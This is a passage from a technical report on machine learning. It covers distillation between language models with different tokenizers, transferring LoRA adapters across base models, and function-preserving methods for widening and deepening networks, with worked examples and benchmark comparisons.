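Ordinary, or forward, KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it most heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, which shifts the heaviest penalty to tokens the student is likely to produce but the teacher is not. A small student can therefore do well under reverse KL by imitating only some of the teacher's likely outputs.

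Because the weights are the student's own probabilities, the student's samples provide an estimate of the sum. Many implementations therefore look only at the token y_t that the student actually wrote, and compute its advantage:

A_t = log p_T(y_t | x_<t) − log p_S(y_t | x_<t)

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 0.2, or about −1.6.

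Both versions need a teacher probability for every token the student wrote, and comparing chunks does not supply one. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "distillation" a probability of 0.40 and the student gave it 0.18, so the advantage of the whole word is log(0.40/0.18), or 0.80. But the student wrote the word as three tokens, "di", "still" and "ation", and the two totals are not enough to determine how much of the 0.80 belongs to each.

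### Working with whole chunks

The method that Niu and colleagues published in June 2026 divides the teacher's log-probability for a chunk in proportion to the student's own log-probabilities. If L_T and L_S are the two models' log-probabilities for the chunk, student token i has the advantage

A_i = (L_T / L_S − 1) · log p_S(i)

This gives 0.43 to "di", 0.32 to "still" and 0.05 to "ation". The largest share goes to the token to which the student assigned the lowest probability. This split is a convention, since the teacher provides no information about the individual parts of the word.

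Niu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 400,000 answers written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, then trained it on-policy with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. On-policy training raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, science and programming from 35.1 to 40.7, while ALM reached 35.7 from the same starting point. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 20,000 on-policy samples raised the score from 38.5 to 44.4. They estimate that further fine-tuning would have needed 482,000 more examples and 24 times the computation for the same gain, although they extrapolated this from only two checkpoints. They also measured a gain of 5.5 points for a Qwen student that shared its teacher's tokenizer, compared with 5.6 for Llama. This suggests that the tokenizer mismatch reduced the gain very little, but the Qwen student started 17.5 points higher and may have had less room to improve.

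A later replication in *CAST* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found no gain. It used the same teacher, the same Llama model and 400,000 fine-tuning examples from the same collection. The Llama student averaged 42.1 after fine-tuning and 41.8 after the June method. A Mistral-7B student fell from 44.3 to 41.4. The two studies may differ in their starting models or grading. The fine-tuned Llama of Niu and colleagues scored 1.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing yields about 25%, while the replication's scored 37.4%. *CAST* describes an even split within each chunk, so the replication may also have divided the scores differently.

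Yang, Wu and colleagues argue that it matters how the total is divided among tokens. Their own method gives more of it to tokens the student is uncertain about, and less to tokens where the teacher's scores change abruptly. It also keeps the student close to its fine-tuned starting point on tokens that have no teacher score. The averages rose to 43.9 for Llama and 47.2 for Mistral, 1.8 and 2.9 points above fine-tuning. The gain was larger for Mistral, although only 19% of Qwen's vocabulary has a match in Mistral's, compared with 72% in Llama's.

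*SimCT* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models on a shared list of candidates, so it doesn't have to divide the score. The list contains every shared token and the chunks that the tokenizers split differently. If the teacher splits "happy" into "hap" and "py" and the student splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y", the whole word becomes a candidate. Each candidate's score is its average log-probability per token, and the method rescales all the scores into probabilities before applying reverse KL. Averaging keeps long chunks from looking too improbable, but it can also make the models appear to differ when they agree. If both models give "happy" a probability of 0.01, the values before rescaling are 0.1 for the teacher's two tokens and about 0.22 for the student's three. In a test on one pair of models, averaging still worked better than using the raw probabilities.

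Phi-4-mini averaged 51.3 on four mathematics and programming tests after fine-tuning on 10,000 answers written by its teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Further on-policy training using only the tokens the two models share raised the average to 52.0, while SimCT raised it to 55.1. Gemma-2-2B students gained only 1.9 points over fine-tuning when the teacher was Qwen and 1.5 when it was a Phi model.

### Converting the teacher's probabilities

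Another solution is to calculate what the teacher's probabilities would be if it used the student's tokenizer. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) showed how to do this exactly for byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way of building a tokenizer. BPE starts with single bytes, which for English text are single characters, and adds tokens one at a time by merging two existing ones. It might first merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the".

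Suppose the teacher predicts the six tokens below, and the student's vocabulary contains "the", "th", "t" and "a" but not "they" or "this".

| Teacher token | Probability | Begins with "th" | Longest student token it begins with |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.40 | yes | "the" |
| "they" | 0.10 | yes | "the" |
| "this" | 0.15 | yes | "th" |
| "th" | 0.05 | yes | "th" |
| "t" | 0.05 | no | "t" |
| "a" | 0.25 | no | "a" |

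The probability that the next bytes begin with "th" is the total probability of all the teacher tokens that begin with "th", which is 0.70. The token "t" followed by an "h" could also produce these bytes, but the teacher's tokenizer would have merged the two letters.

The student's token "th" has a lower probability than 0.70, because the student's tokenizer uses "the" whenever an "e" follows. The algorithm of Phan and colleagues accounts for this by undoing the student's merges, starting with the last. Whenever a sequence ends in the left half of a merged token, the algorithm subtracts the probability that the right half follows:

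P(token "th") = P(bytes "th") − P(bytes "the") = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

Each subtraction can require others, so in the worst case the number of model evaluations grows exponentially with the number of merges. Large vocabularies have more than 100,000 merges. Phan and colleagues therefore also give an approximation based on beam search, which follows only the most probable continuations. The approximation takes about half a second per token, so scoring a 10,000-token answer one token at a time would take well over an hour.

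That is too slow for ordinary on-policy training, which Phan and colleagues leave to future work. Instead, they scored up to five candidate tokens per position in advance, on 7,500 fixed examples from GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the teacher, a Gemma-2-2B student improved from 52.3% before training to 55.6%. The student reached 53.5% with ALM and 47.9% with fine-tuning on the example solutions alone.

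### Byte-prefix marginalization

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (BPM), get the same 0.20 with much less computation. BPM adds each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it begins with, as in the last column of the table. "The" receives 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 and "th" receives 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. BPM puts any probability that matches no student token into a residual category, so the total is always 1. The mapping depends only on the two vocabularies, and BPM needs only one pass of the teacher over the student's answer.

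BPM also provides targets partway through a teacher token. Suppose the student writes "th" and then "is", where the teacher has the single token "this". After "th", BPM keeps only the teacher tokens that begin with "th" and divides their probabilities by 0.70. The target for "is" is then 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21. Each student token has its own target, so there is no chunk score to divide among them.

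The opposite case, in which one student token spans several teacher tokens, needs a correction. For example, the marker that closes a model's reasoning may be one token for the student and three for the teacher. Almost no single teacher token begins with the whole marker, so the basic rule would give the marker a probability near zero and train the student never to stop reasoning. BPM instead multiplies the teacher's probabilities for the three pieces in sequence, for example 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.60. This is a lower bound, because the teacher could also have produced the marker from other pieces. Positions that need this correction or have no BPM target make up less than 1% of the total. BPM also assumes that the student's tokenizer always takes the longest matching token. BPE occasionally does not, but Wang and colleagues detected no difference in their checks.

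They trained Qwen3.5-2B with three teachers on 20,000 mathematics and programming prompts. As a separate comparison, they fine-tuned the same student on answers that each teacher had written to those prompts. The figures are average scores on six benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-32B teacher | GLM-Z1-9B teacher | MiniMax-M2.7 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher-written text | 33.8 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
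| SimCT | 35.3 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| BPM, reverse KL | 36.8 | 36.8 | 28.5 |
| BPM, forward KL | 39.0 | 41.5 | 38.7 |
| Teacher, for reference | 67.4 | 63.0 | 65.4 |

This is a better comparison with fine-tuning than those by Niu and colleagues or Sun and colleagues, whose on-policy runs had extra training because they started from a fine-tuned model. BPM with forward KL beat fine-tuning by 5.2 to 12.3 points overall, but fine-tuning did better on two of the three programming tests with the Qwen teacher. Forward KL also beat reverse KL with every teacher, although reverse KL is the standard choice for on-policy training.

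An early version of BPM made the student worse at programming. With the GLM teacher, the share of generated programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9% during training because the student began to indent its code wrongly. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to positions that contained only spaces or tabs. The teacher's probabilities at these positions partly reflected how its tokenizer groups spaces, and the student learned this as if it were a preference about indentation. Excluding these positions, about 3.5% of those in the programming data, prevented the drop, while excluding the same number of other positions at random did not.

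### Coverage or reliability

The whitespace failure suggests that some positions are better left out of training. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Bingxi Hou and colleagues, October 2026) takes this idea much further. Its method trains only where one student token covers exactly the same text as one teacher token, and compares only tokens that both vocabularies contain.

This strict rule discards relatively little. Across three pairs of models, 86% to 97% of the tokens the students wrote had an exact counterpart. At those positions, the shared vocabulary held at least 99.7% of the teacher's probability on average. The pair with the least similar vocabularies had the highest share of exact counterparts, because the measure of vocabulary similarity gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones.

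Hou and colleagues then added the missing chunks back, with a loss equal to the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each chunk. They tried six weights for this loss on each pair. All 18 runs scored lower than strict training, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Strict training also beat SimCT:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.2-3B | Granite-4.1-8B to Phi-4-mini | Granite-4.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B-Base |
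|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 36.6 | 29.6 |
| SimCT | 31.6 | 41.7 | 46.1 |
| Strict, all shared tokens | 32.9 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
| Strict, student's 16 likeliest shared tokens | 32.6 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

The comparison does not include fine-tuning on teacher-written text. When Granite-4.1-8B was trained with a much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B, strict training with 16 tokens reached 62.5 and SimCT reached 56.3.

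To explain why the chunk loss did harm, Hou and colleagues compared the weight changes that the two losses would produce. The directions of these changes were almost unrelated for two pairs and partly opposed at first for the third, and the chunk loss grew stronger relative to the strict loss during training. But by the end, the changes from two random halves of the strict loss also agreed only weakly, so weak agreement is not unique to the chunk loss.

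The results contradict those of Sun and colleagues, who found that scores rose as they included more of the mismatched chunks. The different losses may explain the disagreement. SimCT compares a chunk with many alternatives, while the squared loss uses only the text that the student wrote. The October experiments therefore show that one way of using the chunks is harmful, but they don't settle whether the chunks contain useful information.

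*Beyond Token Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ESCD, a method that changes what the student learns partway through a teacher token. Suppose the teacher favours "Bread" and the student has written "Br". Both "ead" and "eads" would complete the word. BPM sets a separate target for each, whereas ESCD trains only their combined probability and leaves the split between them open. With Qwen3.5-2B as the student, ESCD beat BPM on all six benchmarks with both a Qwen and a GLM teacher. With the Qwen teacher, the share of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved rose from 15.4% to 31.0%. These gains support the emphasis on reliability, because ESCD's targets are less precise where the tokenizers disagree. They are also evidence against discarding those positions.

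ESCD also worked with very large teachers. With a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and no prior fine-tuning, it raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's score on a set of olympiad-level science problems from 48 to 51, while BPM left it at 48. Liu and colleagues also used the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.7-Code to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they trained the student on-policy with BPM from the start, it repeated itself and ended answers too early, so they gave it ordinary fine-tuning first, which raised its score on the same problems from 61 to 68. BPM then raised it to 69 and ESCD to 72.

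Hou and colleagues did not test BPM or ESCD, so the strict method has not yet been compared with its strongest rivals. BPM's large leads over SimCT are weak evidence that covering more positions helps. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-2B, 99.65% of student positions already align one to one, which leaves few to recover. More than half of BPM's 3.7-point lead in that pair disappears when BPM uses reverse KL, as SimCT does. With the GLM teacher, about 6% of positions are mismatched, and BPM still leads by 10.5 points under reverse KL. But Wang and colleagues found that the SimCT student in that pair had collapsed into repetition, so the lead may reflect unstable training more than the extra positions.

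## Moving a LoRA adapter to another base model

Distillation always requires training the student. Loading a trait already stored as a small weight update into another model would avoid that training, but in practice such an update fits only one version of one model. Apple's documentation, for example, ties each adapter to a particular version of its on-device language model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

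### What an adapter stores

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to some of its matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d_out rows and d_in columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The rank r is small. With r = 16, an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B contains 17.4 million numbers and takes up 35 megabytes, while the model has 1.7 billion weights.

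For an input x, the adapted layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx. Training adjusts B and A to correct W₀x, given the inputs that the earlier frozen layers produce and how the later frozen layers use the result. BA therefore doesn't encode a skill or preference on its own.

The two toy networks from the start of the report show this. They compute the same function, but their hidden units are in opposite orders. Suppose fine-tuning makes network A respond more strongly to positive numbers by adding 1 to its first output weight, so that its output at x = 2 rises from 6 to 8. The same addition to network B makes it respond more strongly to negative numbers instead. Its output at x = 2 stays at 6, and its output at x = −2 rises from 2 to 4.

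### Shapes, layers and coordinates

Three model upgrades that Chen and colleagues studied each present a different obstacle. Phi-4-mini has 32 layers of the same width as Phi-3.5-mini's, but the matrix that begins each attention step has a different shape, so the old update for that matrix cannot be added to the new one. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers instead of Qwen3-1.7B's 28, and 18 of the 24 use a different attention mechanism, so parts of an old adapter have no counterpart in the new model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has the same shapes and number of layers as Qwen3-4B, so the old adapter loads without an error, but the activations it was trained on have changed.

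A little algebra shows what a change of coordinates does to an adapter. Suppose the target model computes exactly the same function as the source, but with rotated activations. If x and y are the input and output of a layer in the source, the target has x′ = Q_in x and y′ = Q_out y. Its weight matrix must then be W₀′ = Q_out W₀ Q_inᵀ. With the factor α/r included in B, the adapted source computes y = (W₀ + BA)x. In the target's coordinates this becomes

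y′ = Q_out (W₀ + BA) Q_inᵀ x′ = (W₀′ + Q_out BA Q_inᵀ) x′

The target therefore needs the update Q_out BA Q_inᵀ. This has the same rank as BA, so a perfect conversion exists in this ideal case. In practice, the rotations Q_out and Q_in are unknown, and two real models are at best approximately rotated copies of each other.

*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) tested reuse on seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The seven had identical shapes but came from different pretraining runs. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each model on each of eight image-classification tasks. A model's own adapter raised its average accuracy from 59.9% to 90.3%. Giving it the sum of the six adapters trained for the other models raised accuracy by only 0.06 points.

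The weight updates for different models were also nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.0013, compared with 0.42 for two adapters trained on the same model from different random seeds. But a single adapter trained on all seven models at once reached 89.3%. One update can therefore work on several independently pretrained models, but training on only one of them does not produce such an update.

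### Projecting adapters between related image models

Several conversion methods start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ = UΣVᵀ

Each term measures how far the input points along the direction v_k, multiplies the result by the singular value σ_k, and writes the product along u_k. The terms are ordered from largest singular value to smallest.

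Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed an adapter for transfer between versions of an image generator. It keeps the source's directions fixed and learns only changes to the 320 largest singular values of each matrix. To move it, the method pairs source and target layers whose singular directions span similar spaces, skips layers without a good match, and projects the update ΔW_s onto the target's directions:

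ΔW_t = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW_s V_t V_tᵀ

This projection removes any part of the update that lies outside the directions the target's matrix uses, but it does not rotate the update. When the matrix is square and all its singular directions are used, U_tU_tᵀ and V_tV_tᵀ are both the identity, so the projection just copies the update. The method therefore depends on source and target already having similar coordinates. That is plausible for the models in the experiments, such as Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also used the weights to estimate the difficulty of transfer, and found it higher between the SDXL family and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 family than within either.

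A high score on HPSv2, which predicts how much people will like an image and how well it fits the prompt, does not show that a style has transferred. SSD-1B scored 0.270 with a transferred adapter for an origami style and 0.244 with a retrained one, but a later paper by the same group gives it a score of 0.271 for the same style with no adapter.

That later paper, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), measured style directly. It introduced ProLoRA, which moves ordinary LoRA adapters. Such adapters can also act outside the directions that the source matrix uses, so ProLoRA splits the update into a part inside those directions and a part outside them. It then projects each part onto the corresponding space in the target. The results for moving adapters from SDXL to SSD-1B were:

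| Adapter on SSD-1B | Origami: style distance from images made with a retrained adapter (lower is better) | Specific objects: image similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Copied between similar layers | 0.166 | 0.475 |
| ProLoRA | 0.025 | 0.501 |
| Retrained on SSD-1B | reference | 0.539 |

Copying alone gave two thirds of the benefit of retraining for objects, which suggests that the two models share much of their coordinate system. ProLoRA raised this to about four fifths, and its advantage over copying was much larger for style. Repeated transfers can add errors. Passing the origami adapter through an intermediate model between versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the style distance from 0.0025 to 0.0045, but the distances for two other styles hardly changed.

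There is less evidence for language models. The *LoRA-X* paper includes one small test of transfer between two TinyLlama checkpoints. The transferred adapter scored 0.88 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text, and a retrained one scored 0.86. The paper gives no score for the target model without an adapter, so it is unclear how much the transferred adapter contributed.

### Cross-LoRA and the order of singular directions

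Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, aimed at the harder case of unrelated language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their method uses no data or training and takes less than 20 minutes. It has three steps:

1. Decompose the corresponding weight matrices of the two models and keep the 320 leading singular directions of each.
2. Find the matrix P that minimizes ‖PU_s − U_t‖², and do the same for V_s and V_t.
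3. Project the source's update onto the aligned directions.

The idea works in the ideal case above. If the target's matrix is Q_out W₀ Q_inᵀ, it has the same singular values as the source's, and its directions are Q_out u_k and Q_in v_k. Matching directions in order of singular value would then reveal the rotations from the weights alone, but the signs of the directions would remain ambiguous, because flipping both u_k and v_k leaves the matrix unchanged. If an adapter reads from v_j and writes to u_k, where j ≠ k, that part of it could come out with the wrong sign.

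For real models, the method assumes that directions with the same number have the same role. Step 2 cannot test this assumption. The columns of U_s are perpendicular and have length 1, so P = U_tU_sᵀ always gives an error of exactly zero, even if U_s is random. The "aligned" directions are then simply the target's own. For matrices of equal shape, step 3 becomes the *LoRA-X* projection restricted to 320 directions, which again rotates nothing. For matrices of different shapes, the printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes do not fit. The natural correction is

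ΔW_t = U_t (U_sᵀ ΔW_s V_s) V_tᵀ

which moves whatever the adapter does along the source's k-th direction to the target's k-th direction.

In a *LoRA-X* experiment that bears on this assumption, Farhadzadeh and colleagues copied the changes in singular values onto the target's directions with the same numbers. In the transfer from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a slimmed-down version of it, copying had an HPSv2 score of 0.124, compared with 0.307 for the projection. From SDXL to SSD-1B, the two methods scored almost the same. Directions with the same number can therefore fail to correspond even in closely related models, and there is less reason to expect them to match between Qwen and Gemma.

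Xia and colleagues tested transferred adapters on four multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common sense. These are the averages of the scores they report:

| Target model | Untouched | Cross-LoRA | Adapter retrained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.5 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.1 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |

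On average, the transferred adapters added 0.5 points and the retrained ones 0.8. Cross-LoRA's results are close to those of retraining mainly because retraining added so little. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the transferred adapter changed the score by less than half a point. About four fifths of the total gain came from two results on ARC-Challenge, a science test with roughly 1,000 questions. A single score on that test has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

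A comparison with simple resizing gives Cross-LoRA some support. On ARC-Challenge, an adapter moved from Qwen to Llama scored 70.7% with Cross-LoRA and 68.2% when its matrices were resized directly. On the easier version of the test, the scores were 83.3% and 83.2%. A better test would use a trait that the target model clearly lacks and include a control that shuffles the order of the source's singular directions. *DART* (2026), a paper on video models, makes the related point that preserving an update's rank or spectral energy (the sum of its squared singular values) does not establish that its effect has survived.

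Another weight-based method failed on a trait that was easy to measure. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. They then moved the adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini with LoRASuite, a published method that maps adapter weights between models. Accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the unmodified Phi-4-mini and 57.2% after retraining. The released code did not support these models, so they wrote their own version. That version produced unusually large updates, so the failure may be partly due to their implementation.

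### Task vectors and Git Re-Basin

A task vector is the difference τ = θ* − θ₀ between a fine-tuned model's weights θ* and its base model's weights θ₀. A LoRA adapter is a low-rank task vector. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes that adding and subtracting task vectors usually assumes a shared initialization. Using τ on an independently pretrained model requires translating it first.

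The background to this work is linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier between them is close to zero, so every blend (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ between 0 and 1, performs about as well as the originals. This is often true of fine-tuned copies of one base model, but usually not of independently trained networks.

Git Re-Basin, the method of Ainsworth and colleagues, tries to create this connectivity by reordering the units of one network. One version searches for permutation matrices P_l, one for each layer l, that maximize the total similarity between the weights of A and the reordered weights of B:

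Σ_l ⟨ W_l^A , P_l W_l^B P_{l−1}ᵀ ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the results. The method finds the best ordering for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next, and repeats until no ordering changes. In wide enough image classifiers, this removed the barrier between separately trained networks. The same permutations can reorder a task vector.

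*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies the idea to task vectors in transformers. It reports that earlier successes were limited to simple feed-forward and convolutional networks. Attention units are grouped into heads, so a valid reordering can swap whole heads, or units within a head, but cannot mix units from different heads. Reordering may not be enough, since Theus and colleagues also needed rotations to align their small language models closely.

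*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) introduces Theseus, which runs both models on the same inputs and fits rotations between their activations. It then looks for a target update that reproduces the source update's effect on each layer. This method comes closest to the formula Q_out BA Q_inᵀ and also works for models of different widths. Theseus outperformed earlier methods on image and language tasks. Unlike Cross-LoRA, it needs example inputs, though it does not train the target.

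### How far a base model can change

When a new release continues the training of the old model, the coordinates may change so little that an adapter still works. Let Δ be the change in the base weights and τ the adapter's update. For small changes, the loss on the adapter's task is approximately

L(θ + Δ + τ) ≈ L(θ + Δ) + L(θ + τ) − L(θ) + τᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ. The last term is the interaction between the two changes. A long update can leave the adapter intact if it hardly affects the directions that the adapter uses, and a short one can damage it.

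In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, for 6,000 steps each. After every stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original model but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, although the base model had by then received the most additional training. Xu and colleagues suggest that news may resemble the original pretraining data more closely than the other texts do.

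These updates were simulated, but Chen and colleagues tested a real one, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using personal film-tagging adapters for 19 users. When they copied the adapters unchanged, average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and results got worse for 18 of the 19 users. The copied adapters also got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. They still did better than a general adapter without personal data, which scored 44.5%. Retraining the adapters brought accuracy to 58.3%.

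In these experiments, an adapter kept part of its effect when the new model was derived from the old one, and almost none when the two models had the same shape but were pretrained separately. No study has found a fixed amount of training after which adapters stop working.

An outdated adapter can also serve as a starting point for further training. *GRAFT* (2026) uses this approach to learn new tasks on a different base model. Xu and colleagues searched for the best weighted combination of the old adapter and the change in the base model, then trained from there. On MNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, this reached 91% accuracy about nine times as fast as training from scratch and four times as fast as starting from the unchanged adapter. Final accuracy differed much less, averaging 89.9% across six tasks with their method, 89.2% from the unchanged adapter and 88.8% from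 scratch.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. In their Qwen3-4B update, retraining from the old personal adapter gave accuracy 1.0 point lower than retraining from the new model's general adapter. The general adapter was already trained on the film-tagging task, so it was a stronger baseline than training from scratch.

### Training a new adapter from the old model's answers

The most reliable way to move an adapter's trait between unrelated models is to train a new adapter on text generated with the old one, rather than reuse the old adapter's weights. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of this approach. While training the original adapter, the method also trains a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real task examples from synthetic ones. Later, the new base model writes synthetic questions based on five saved examples, and the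 discriminator keeps those that look real. The old model with its adapter answers them, and the new adapter learns from the answers.

This is distillation through generated text, so differences in shape, layers and coordinates do not matter. On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B with its adapters averaged 43.3%, and Gemma-7B without an adapter averaged 37.8%. After the transfer, Gemma scored between 44.1% and 45.4%, depending on the discriminator. On 57 knowledge tests, it improved only from 60.5% to about 61.2%. Llama with its adapters scored 45.9% on those tests, so learning from a much weaker teacher did not lower Gemma's score. The results do not include a comparison with an adapter retrained on the original data.

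Chen and colleagues provide that comparison in their film-tagging test. Their system, Heirloom, records the probability that the old personal model gives to each of the 15 tags and trains a new adapter to match these probabilities. Because it compares tags and not tokens, the tokenizers can differ. Accuracy on the new models was as follows:

| Adapter on the new model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
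|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 34.3 | 26.3 |
| General adapter, no personal data | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Heirloom, synthetic film descriptions with Trans-LoRA's filter | 53.1 | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| Heirloom, the user's own films without their tags | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Retrained on the user's films and tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Old model with the old adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |

Without access to the user's tags, Heirloom came within 1.7 points of retraining. As a control, Chen and colleagues replaced the personal teacher with the old model's general adapter and kept the same films. Accuracy fell to about 43–44% in all three upgrades, so most of the benefit came from the preferences the personal model had learned. Trans-LoRA's filter added only 0.0 to 0.6 points over unfiltered synthetic descriptions.

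Heirloom requires computation that weight conversion avoids. On a phone, the upgrade to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Heirloom also copies the old model's mistakes, not just its correct answers. When Chen and colleagues tested headline writing, retraining on the user's own headlines beat Heirloom by 0.8 and 1.0 points in the two Qwen upgrades, on a measure of word overlap. The old models scored about 13 on that measure.

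## Growing a larger network from a smaller trained one

A developer who has not yet trained the larger model can build it out of the smaller one, which avoids having to fit an adapter to an existing model. The larger model then starts with the smaller model's tokenizer, its internal coordinates and, if the expansion is exact, its behaviour. The method cannot transfer a trait into a larger model that is already trained.

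Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, call an expansion function-preserving if, for every input x,

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′)

where f is the small network with weights θ and g is the larger one with weights θ′. Training then continues from θ′. They tested the idea on image classifiers. A widened network reached the same final accuracy as one trained from random weights, but sooner.

### Widening and deepening

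To widen network A from the start of the report, one can copy its first hidden unit along with the unit's input weight. The two copies must then share the unit's output weight of 3, taking 1.5 each:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| First unit copied, weights unchanged | 1, 1, −1 | 3, 3, 1 | 12 | 2 |
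| First unit copied, output weight halved | 1, 1, −1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 6 | 2 |

In a deep network, the inputs to each layer also double in width. If the vector x becomes (x, x), a weight matrix W becomes four blocks of W/2. Each half of the output is then (W/2)x + (W/2)x = Wx, so every layer passes a doubled copy of the original vector to the next. The last layer adds the two halves together and produces the original logits.

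To deepen a network, Chen and colleagues insert a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. This works for units that replace negative values with zero, because doing so twice changes nothing, but it fails for some other kinds of unit. Transformers offer an easier way, because each block adds its result to the residual stream:

h_new = h + W_out σ(W_in h)

Suppose h is (2, 5) and a hidden unit in the new block has the value 7. If the output projection W_out is all zeros, the block adds (0, 0) and h stays at (2, 5). The block can still learn because the gradient for each of the unit's output weights is proportional to 7, so the first training step can move W_out away from zero. The weights in W_in can then start to change at the next step. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) notes that the block's other weights can be random or copied from another layer.

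### Normalization, attention heads and identical copies

Many transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1). Repeating the whole vector to get (1, 3, 1, 3) leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged, so LayerNorm still turns each copy into (−1, 1). But copying only the 3 gives (1, 3, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) instead of (−1, 1, 1).

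In *bert2BERT*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021) extended Net2Net to transformers and accepted this error. Their main test used BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. Doubling the width of a small BERT model from 384 to 768 left its loss at 1.89. Widening another from 512 to 768 raised its loss from 1.67 to 1.70, an increase they attribute to normalization. When they filled the new positions with random numbers instead of copies, the loss was 6.45.

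LEMON removes the error by padding the vector with its mean. In the example, (1, 3) becomes (1, 3, 2), and LayerNorm gives (−1.22, 1.22, 0). Multiplying by √(2/3) recovers the original output of −1 and 1, and the added position contributes nothing because its value is 0.

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which compares token positions in its own way. Heads can be added in the same way as hidden units, by copying a whole head and dividing its outgoing weights between the copies. Enlarging a head also requires a correction to its scores. A head scores two positions by q·k/√d, where q and k are vectors of length d. Repeating every entry of both vectors doubles q·k but increases √d only by a factor of √2, so every score comes out √2 times too large. *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a widening method called HyperCloning, which divides the queries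 q by √2 to compensate.

Copying also hinders later training. In the widened toy network, the two copies have the same value and the same output weight, so they receive the same gradient and would change by the same amount at every step. The three-unit network could then never do more than the two-unit one. To make the copies diverge, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens rely on dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, or add a little noise, in which case the wider network only approximately preserves the original's function.

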